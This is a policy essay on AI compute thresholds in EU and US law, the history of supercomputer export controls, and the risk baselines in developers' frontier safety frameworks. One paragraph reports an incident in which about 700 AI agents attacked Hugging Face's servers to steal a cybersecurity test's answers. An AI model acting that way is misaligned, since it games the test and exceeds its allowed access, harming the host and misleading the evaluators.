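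Anthropic had led people to expect otherwise. In March 2025 the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). Some later models probably are bigger. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 FLOP, while several versions of the smaller Opus did not. Nesov also guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then could cut this to a third. If so, Anthropic could now train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold.

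*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish's view that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that progress may accelerate without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a single run. Anthropic described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to bring in more of its own models than of most other developers'.

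That makes the recommendation more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that burden them most. Erben and colleagues propose the opposite change for the EU, raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic would lower one from 10^26 to 10^25. The EU proposal is mainly a response to training runs getting larger, and Anthropic's to runs of a given size producing more capable models.

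McCandlish also says that reliance on 10^26 kept an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts open models, outside the rules, but this example is less certain. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A California official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the state's law. The official may have meant either the compute threshold or the amount of harm that makes an incident reportable. LawAI, a research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the laws in California, New York and Illinois required a report.

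### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete, according to Heim and Koessler's summary. Her argument has become stronger since then. Leading models have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, reinforcement learning has made models with nearly equal pretraining loss differ in ability, and distillation can transfer an ability to a much smaller model.

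Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of the compute threshold. They would use it only as a first filter, which has to work before training is finished, when there is nothing to test yet. They would also let regulators lift precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, so mistakenly including a harmless model would lead only to a notification and some testing.

The reply is convincing for harmless models above the threshold, but much less so for dangerous models below it. Developers have to test models above the threshold, and those tests can show that a model is harmless, but the law doesn't require tests below the threshold, so nothing in the filter would catch a dangerous model there. California's legislature recognised this possibility in the text of its law, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic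 risk and require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

If compute is only a first filter, the threshold should be low and the duties it triggers should be light. The EU's threshold is low and developers can rebut the presumption of risk, but its initial duties are heavier than simple notification. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover more of today's capable models, but if efficiency triples each year, models with the same abilities would fall below it again in about two years. A regulator could lower it further and cover many more small developers, or add other tests for inclusion, such as a model's measured abilities or its number of users. California's government is considering rules that depend less on size. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include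 baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

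## Who may change a legal threshold and on what grounds

A compute threshold gradually stops matching the model abilities lawmakers chose it to capture. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, while a California state agency can only recommend a change to the legislature. The EU and California laws both give technical progress as a reason to revise the threshold, but neither mentions how well society can withstand harm from AI models.

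### A power the European Commission has not used

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation approves of how this definition can evolve without anyone amending a figure. Regulators also need something easier to check, so Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

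Under Article 52, a developer can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, and it can attach evidence that the model poses no such risk despite its size. The evidence must concern the model's own characteristics, which in practice means showing that it is weaker than the leading models. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

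Article 51(1) also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The EU can therefore act on a small but dangerous model, provided someone notices it. California's definition has no such exception.

The threshold in Article 3(64) rises as the leading models improve, whether or not the danger has changed. Suppose the best models of 2026 can break into a typical hospital's network, and a developer releases a model with the same ability in 2028. If the leading models have improved greatly by then, the developer can truthfully argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, even if hospital networks are as weak as before.

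Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The Commission would do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months.

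The Commission appears not to have used this power as of December 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online text, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and still gives the threshold as 10^25. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act that month but did not change the threshold.

Governments and experts have encouraged the Commission to revise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a rebuttal mechanism. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a threshold review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*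 (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

Keeping the threshold in line with "the state of the art" could mean raising it as training runs get larger or lowering it as algorithms improve. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold.

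### Yearly advice in California

Section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, part of the state's 2025 AI safety law, requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The aim is for "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and for "large frontier developer" to apply to well-resourced companies there. According to the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must take into account:

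- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

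The last three factors favour compute over capability, because a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. Even compute is hard to verify. In November 2026, an open letter urged the EU to build its own capacity to check the compute figures developers report (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of required reports showed nothing filed as of August, and the department appears not to have published a report since. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The department can influence that choice, but a new threshold has no legal force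 until the legislature passes it.

New York and Illinois also use 10^26 operations. New York's law originally covered a model only if the compute for training it also cost at least $100 million, but legislators dropped this condition in March 2026 in favour of California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The condition could have raised the threshold automatically as computing prices fell, since a developer could use twice as much compute before reaching $100 million if the price halved.

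An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, accounted for better algorithms in another way. According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also models trained with less that were expected to match what a 10^26 FLOP model could do in 2024. This would have kept the capability threshold fixed without anyone having to revise the compute figure. However, no model on the market in 2024 had crossed 10^26 FLOP, so developers would have had to compare their planned models with a hypothetical one.

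### Whether better defences could count

Neither Article 51(3) nor section 22757.14 requires anyone to find out whether hospitals, software firms or public health agencies have become better at withstanding AI misuse, or whether attackers have become more numerous. A reviewer could follow either text exactly and still miss a large increase or decrease in the danger.

California has some ways to take society's defences into account when changing its threshold. Its department must assess recent evidence "relevant to the purposes of this chapter", and a study of better defences might qualify because the law is about catastrophic risk. Anyone could have submitted such a study during the comment period. The legislature can also change the law for any reason.

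The EU text leaves less room to change thresholds because defences have improved. The Commission's power to amend them exists to keep them in line with the state of the art, so a delegated act that relied mainly on better-prepared hospitals would be open to legal challenge. The Commission might still argue that defensive tools, such as software that repairs flaws automatically, are "technological developments". It could also point to the Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, which includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety, because better defences make those effects smaller.

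A threshold based on defences would also do badly on California's practical factors. A developer planning a training run can't know how well defended hospitals will be when it releases the model. Outsiders would have to check the defences of thousands of organisations instead of one company's computing records. These are good reasons not to write defences into the definition of a frontier model, but a legislature could still ask for a separate yearly assessment of those defences.

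Even Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), which covers both developers' duties and societal resilience, doesn't tie one to the other. Its resilience recommendations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and fixing software flaws faster. The company says the most important of these investments take years to build. It doesn't propose relaxing developers' duties once the investments are in place, or tightening the duties if governments never pay for them.

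### The dispute over a federal threshold

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, to develop a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks in question and update it regularly. A single definition would stop the various laws from diverging further, and a capability test could catch a distilled model that a FLOP count misses.

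The Center also wants the category to stay relatively small, which could conflict with basing it on capabilities. If 200 models could each help a novice build a biological weapon, a definition based on that ability would cover all 200. Better defences might justify leaving some of them out, but the Center mentions only advances in capability and efficiency as reasons for updating the definition.

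In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic recommends covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models take less compute to train.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text never mentions the company (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone who has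 trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 FLOP. It has two tiers of developers and a $500 million revenue test.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added on 30 November that leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

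Sacks is right that the threshold will cover more companies over time. As computing gets cheaper, more startups will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and the draft's basic definition of a frontier developer has no minimum revenue. The burden on them would depend on which duties apply to the lower tier. His objection is much weaker against the June framework behind the draft, which would have exempted these startups because a company also had to exceed one of the financial thresholds.

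The comparison with 10^27 is less convincing because it leaves out gains in efficiency. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they take about 3.3 years to grow a hundredfold, which puts runs of 10^25 FLOP at the frontier in 2023. But if efficiency also triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do what would have taken almost 4 × 10^26 in 2023, well above the threshold in President Biden's order. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a threshold near 10^27 would miss some of the most capable models on the market.

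Sacks's argument about costs also weakens one reason for trusting Anthropic, which is that its proposal would burden the company itself. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its smaller competitors more. A revenue test that exempts those competitors from the expensive duties would largely address the suspicion that Anthropic would gain this way.

### Leaving the number to an agency

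LawAI, in comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommends that legislators state the purpose of a definition, schedule periodic reviews and name a capable body, with enough information and expertise, to make updates. In the EU, the Commission is such a body, but it has to make updates only "when necessary", with no deadline, and has left the question unresolved since at least July 2025. California sets a yearly deadline, but the agency that has to meet it has no power to make the changes itself.

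Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic had asked in June for agency rulemaking to keep guidance current, but also for safeguards against "overbroad discretion".

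Developers have a legitimate interest in legal certainty. They plan training runs months ahead, and a company that budgeted for a run just below the threshold could acquire new duties halfway through if the threshold were lowered. Bertuzzi presents the EU's decision as a test of how adaptability fits with predictability. But keeping an outdated threshold doesn't provide much predictability if developers expect it to change and don't know when.

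An agency can act on technical evidence without waiting for a vote, but lobbyists also have fewer people to persuade there than in a legislature. France and Germany wanted to raise the EU threshold to help their companies, and that motive is no evidence that the models a higher threshold would exempt are safe. Legislatures face the same pressure. Mowshowitz describes the levels of harm written into American AI laws as a compromise between industry, which wanted them higher, and people worried about AI, who wanted them lower. Cimino said Anthropic's draft took its level directly from California law.

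The 10^26 figure spread in a similar way, from President Biden's order to the three state laws and a House discussion draft. California's duty to align with federal law could lead the state to copy the figure back from a federal law. Each new law that uses the number makes it look better supported than it is.

How much harm an outdated threshold does also depends on what else the law allows. In the EU, developers can rebut the presumption one model at a time if the threshold is too low, though this involves paperwork and delay, and the Commission can designate individual models if it is too high. California's law has neither mechanism, so correcting its definition takes a new statute. New York's amendment shows that a state legislature can act quickly, but a federal law that overrode the states would take away that option. Such a law would need a quicker way to change its own threshold, like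 the one the federal government once used repeatedly for exports of powerful computers.

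## Computer export controls: a threshold that was raised again and again

Between 1991 and 2002, the United States raised its threshold for exporting fast computers almost a thousandfold. Engineers can use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so the government required licences to sell the fastest to countries such as Russia and China. The president could raise the threshold without a vote in Congress, which made it easier to change than the definitions in American AI laws today. But a 1997 law required the president to justify each rise in writing, and those justifications show why the threshold kept moving.

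### From 195 to 190,000

Until the mid-1980s, nearly every sale of a computer to a communist country needed American approval. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, describes how the personal computer made this impractical. Factories around the world were making millions of small machines, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. It kept its controls on supercomputers, which few companies made. Japan, the main rival supplier, had agreed in 1984 to coordinate its controls with America's.

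In 1991 the two governments defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed that officials calculated from the machine's hardware. MTOPS measures speed, whereas the FLOP figures in AI laws count all the arithmetic in a training run. Engineers' desktop workstations soon passed 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because the company's own products exceeded it.

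The first two figures in the table are definitions of a supercomputer. The others are the speeds above which a computer sold to a civilian buyer in a country such as Russia or China needed a licence. The figures from 1996 onwards come from a series of reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, beginning with *Export Controls* (1998).

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Multiple of previous threshold |
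|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Military buyers in these countries faced a lower threshold than civilian buyers, set at 2,000 MTOPS from 1996 and 6,500 from January 2000. The government merged the military and civilian thresholds in August 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) reports that in December 2003 the government stopped requiring licences for any computer up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for sales to embargoed or sanctioned countries.

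Ordinary computers kept catching up with the threshold. By 1998 a personal computer with a Pentium II chip reached about 408 MTOPS, twice the speed of a 1991 "supercomputer". The government left the threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then raised it twelvefold in 18 months. Goodman and colleagues had already complained that officials put off reviews until industry pressure became intense. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government continued to set each new threshold individually.

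### A threshold between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to choose the export threshold. In their view, a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems require a fast computer, if hostile countries have the expertise to use one, and if the government can control who gets one.

The *lower bound* is the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries can buy or build despite export controls. Computers are hard to control if they are small and cheap, if dealers sell them, if owners can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help, or if there are too many to track. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The researchers assumed that a model can no longer be controlled about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market has developed. On this basis they put the lower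 bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

The *upper bound* is the speed at which the next important military uses begin. To find it, the researchers asked American specialists for the smallest machine that could do each job. One group of uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, at about 10,000.

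In 1995, therefore, the government could defend any threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A lower one would have restricted machines that buyers could get anyway, and a higher one would have released machines for military uses that controls could still hinder. By 1997, buyers would have been able to get machines powerful enough for the uses that needed only 7,000 MTOPS. A threshold could still hinder uses that needed 10,000, but no defensible threshold would remain if buyers could ever get machines powerful enough for every use that mattered. Better algorithms also narrow the range of defensible thresholds, because they reduce the computing power that military uses need.

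Goodman and colleagues described the uses below the lower bound as "given up". In 1995 these already included essentially all the basic work on nuclear weapons and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls. They thought it almost inevitable that an adversary would someday use an American computer to design or operate something that harmed Americans. They wanted the government to update both bounds at least once a year, and thought it reasonable for those who most wanted looser controls to share the burden of proving that a use could no longer be controlled.

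### Three years of audits

The Clinton administration relied heavily on this study when it raised the thresholds in January 1996. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while exports of fast computers grew from about 300 to more than 3,300. After the change, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer had military connections. Sellers illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

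GAO found two gaps in the case for raising the threshold in 1996. First, the supporting study gave no empirical evidence that exports of the computers could not be controlled, even though American companies dominated the world market and Japan and Germany had similar export controls. It also never estimated what controlling them would cost. Second, nobody had analysed what Russia, China or other countries of concern could do with faster machines. The study had been assigned this question, but its lead author said that the government did not collect the necessary data.

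The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was a Cold War test that made little sense in a global market. It also argued that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since many military tasks ran well enough on slower machines. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce could cite only the Stanford study. The Defense Department said it had considered the risks in 1995, but supplied no new documents to show how.

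The Department of Energy finished analysing the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the threshold was raised. The department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could also make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because both had gained data from nuclear tests that May. Civilian buyers in all three countries could import such machines without an individual licence.

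The administration justified the July 1999 rise more candidly. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the president acknowledged in his report that militaries used computers of every speed for virtually all purposes, and that the administration was raising the threshold only because it considered the machines too widely available to control. GAO objected that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The new civilian threshold matched the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors. Such computers had reached the market only that summer, and customers needed the manufacturer's help to add processors. The Defense Department expected companies to produce four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but an industry forecast the department had used put sales in 2000 at under 750,000.

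Commerce answered that these terms required judgement. Both departments also argued that the most serious security issue was the health of the American computer industry, on which the armed forces depended. This is the best argument for the rises, because a threshold that made American companies lose their lead could have weakened the country it was meant to protect. However, GAO pointed out that the administration had not shown that licensing was a significant burden, and that only about 6% of exports of fast computers went to the countries in question.

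By the end of 2000, even the auditors thought the controls had stopped working. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explained that anyone with the right skills could link ordinary computers into a cluster that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time. The MTOPS figure applied to single machines and did not account for clusters, much as a training-compute threshold does not account for what someone can do by running many copies of a model. GAO still faulted the president's August report for omitting most of the known military uses. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had listed 172 that ran at up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report mentioned 22.

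The rise to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 finally took clusters into account. *Export Controls* (Westin, 2001), GAO's testimony to the Senate, noted that the new threshold allowed for clusters that the Defense Department did not expect until the end of that year. Until then, buyers could import single machines more powerful than any cluster they could build. All but four of 194 listed military uses could run on computers below the new threshold. The administration also proposed replacing most hardware controls with controls on military software, but nobody had yet developed the software controls.

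The next increase was based partly on a forecast that computers with 32 processors would soon be common. By August 2002, according to IT World Canada, GAO had found that only one of ten companies sold such a computer with the Intel chip in question.

The 2001 change also removed a useful check, which required exporters to notify the government before selling computers somewhat below the licensing threshold. Between February 1998 and September 2000, exporters sent 3,764 notifications, and Commerce asked for a full licence application in 204 cases. Westin reports that 165 of those applications did not lead to a licence. Some were merely incomplete, so the government did not necessarily stop 165 dangerous sales. But officials could pick out doubtful buyers while letting about 95% of the notified sales proceed without a licence. This record supports giving AI models a similar first filter.

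### Beyond control, but not defended against

The administration raised the threshold because it thought it could no longer keep the computers from foreign buyers. It did not show that the United States had become better at withstanding what those buyers might do with them. In the three-term model of danger, the number of users could grow while the other two terms stayed the same. A threshold may rise because control has failed or because society has adapted, but only adaptation makes the capability less dangerous. For example, computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS could help engineers develop sensors for finding submarines, and raising the threshold for military buyers from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS did not make American submarines harder to find.

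A government may still be right to raise a threshold it cannot enforce. Goodman and colleagues warned that futile controls burden exporters and damage the credibility of the whole system. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". But a government that gives up control needs another way to reduce the danger. GAO therefore recommended in 2000 that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures, if any, the country needed against rivals with better computers.

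Defense and Commerce disagreed, saying they were already reviewing similar issues, but they produced no documents to show it. GAO later closed the recommendation with the note "No action taken", and the audits produced no plan for dealing with what rivals could do with the computers. A companion recommendation, to assess the shortcomings of the controls, led to a panel of government and industry experts, which agreed in 2004 to replace the MTOPS calculation with a simpler and better measure called Adjusted Peak Performance.

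Whether control has failed depends partly on the danger. Goodman and colleagues define a controllable product as one that officials and sellers can regulate at a tolerable cost, and they note that the tolerable cost depends on the perceived risk. A government might pay to track 10,000 machines that could each help build a nuclear weapon, but not 10,000 machines that improve weather forecasts. The administration therefore needed a security analysis to know whether the cost of control had become too high, even if it argued that the findings could not restore control once it had failed. Rules can also tighten as a technology spreads, as they did for DNA synthesis screening.

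### Where AI models differ from computers

Someone has to ship, install and repair a computer, so control over a new computer model erodes gradually, over about two years by Goodman and colleagues' estimate. When an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the lower bound rises to that model's abilities the same day. A mistaken release of weights also lasts longer than a mistaken computer export, because a copied file does not wear out. One maker of fast computers said that customers removed half its systems within four years.

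A closed model is easier to control than an exported computer. GAO found that American officials who inspected a computer abroad could confirm that it was still there but not how its owner used it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and cut off a user.

A country without the factories to build fighter aircraft had little use for a fast computer to design them. An AI model, by contrast, can supply some of the expertise its user lacks, so its spread may create capable attackers as well as equip existing ones.

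Millions of ordinary sales put computers beyond the reach of export controls, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that American exports of computers and parts had helped create the foreign supply. With AI, publishing a single model can have the same effect, and other developers may then cite that model as a reason to loosen their own thresholds.

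## Developers' red lines and the baseline they are measured against

AI developers have written rules for how they may respond if a rival releases a dangerous model first. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. Anthropic used to promise to follow its own safety recommendations whatever other companies did, but it no longer does. Whether a model crosses one of these developers' red lines often depends on the baseline the developer chose.

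### The years written into the red lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing it.

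A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This baseline predates ChatGPT, so help from any later chatbot counts as uplift.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, uses a later baseline year for one of its biological thresholds, which concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses this threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline includes whatever help GPT-4 could give.

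| Threshold | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology (High) | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (High) | OpenAI's researchers as they worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (Critical) | The pace of AI progress in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Existing bottlenecks and hardened targets, with no year given |
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | No baseline stated |
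| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, automated research | The fastest sustained AI progress without much help from AI |

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no year attached, and they can move with society's defences. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Suppose a model can do this in 2026, but by 2029 software companies have fixed the kinds of flaw it exploits. The same model would no longer meet the definition, even though the wording had stayed the same. The biological threshold doesn't move in this way because it measures how much a novice gains over the tools of 2021, and a stockpile of vaccines makes an attack less harmful without changing that gain.

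A company can also change a baseline by clarifying it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, the rate of AI progress doubles compared with its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In July 2026 the company considered what would follow if the rate stayed level but would have slowed sharply without AI tools. If it would have halved without them, the tools have doubled it, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may continue. This makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

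Google DeepMind (2025) calls its red lines Critical Capability Levels. The company narrowed their definitions in September 2025 to the threats that need the most rigorous response, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so the exact position of the line matters less.

### Which dangers OpenAI tracks

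OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Each danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

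Societal adaptation could loosen the policy most directly through this last criterion. If a harm developed slowly and society found a reliable way to stop it, the harm would no longer qualify, and OpenAI could stop tracking it at its next review.

OpenAI has already used a related argument to drop persuasion from version 2 of its framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The first version had set a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's reasons for the change were that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at "a systemic or societal level".

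In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts that persuasion calls for a response from society but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI. The objection is a good one, because the need for society's defences does not mean they are in place, and OpenAI did not show that people had become harder to manipulate. OpenAI's other reason for its decision doesn't depend on defences, so the decision could still be right.

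The law has since brought a similar risk back into OpenAI's policies. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with legal requirements, including California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. Unlike the *Preparedness Framework*, it depends on legal compute thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it listed harmful manipulation among the risks covered.

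### How small increases add up

Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and each of five successive models raises that chance by 15% of its previous value. The chance rises to 11.5%, 13.2%, 15.2%, 17.5% and finally 20.1%. It has doubled, but no model raised it by more than about 2.6 percentage points over its predecessor.

If a company requires stronger safeguards once a model raises the chance by half, then measured against a 2021 baseline, the third release is the first to need them. No release needs them if each is compared only with the previous model. If the second model came out in 2023 and the company used that year as its baseline, the measured increase for the fifth model would be 52% instead of 101%.

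Two companies that take turns releasing the five models can produce the same result if each compares its new model with the other's latest.

### The case against a frozen baseline

A company deciding whether to release the fifth model could object that the comparison with 2021 is hardly relevant. If attackers can already download an open-weight model that gives them a 19% chance of success, releasing the new model would raise that chance by only about one percentage point. Strict safeguards would then inconvenience many biologists and doctors for almost no gain in safety.

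A fixed baseline also doesn't account for improvements in defences. An uplift test measures whether a novice can complete a procedure in a laboratory, not whether a DNA supplier would have refused the order or a health agency would have contained the outbreak. If defences since 2021 have halved the chance that a completed procedure leads to harm, a novice whose chance of completing it has doubled is no more dangerous than before.

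Frozen baselines also become less useful with age. In ten years, even small free models may help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did. If nearly every model is over the red line, developers can no longer use it to identify the models that need special care. Testing also gets harder, because the comparison group has to work without the AI that search engines and laboratory software increasingly include.

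These objections are a reason to add a current baseline, but not to drop the frozen one. The frozen baseline measures how much AI helps an attacker in total, which affects the attacker's chance of success. The current baseline measures what withholding one particular model would achieve. If the total is alarming and the marginal risk from one model is small, the danger is real but one company's restraint can do little about it, so governments, other developers and defenders have to act.

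Anthropic's policy comes close to this. The company has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI's clause on marginal risk applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of ability, but only if it:

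- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim

The last condition is weak when the rival is careless. If the rival has published its model's weights with no effective safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does will be more protective. Any real limit then depends mainly on the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that is met. The clause sets no baseline for overall risk, so each in a series of relaxations could look insignificant, as the five releases did. The duty to announce the change is more useful, because it gives outsiders a chance to object.

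Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of senior staff, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

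Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Under its earlier policy, it had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. For new biological weapons, the industry recommendation probably requires security that would defeat even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more of the ways people might use a model to develop such weapons.

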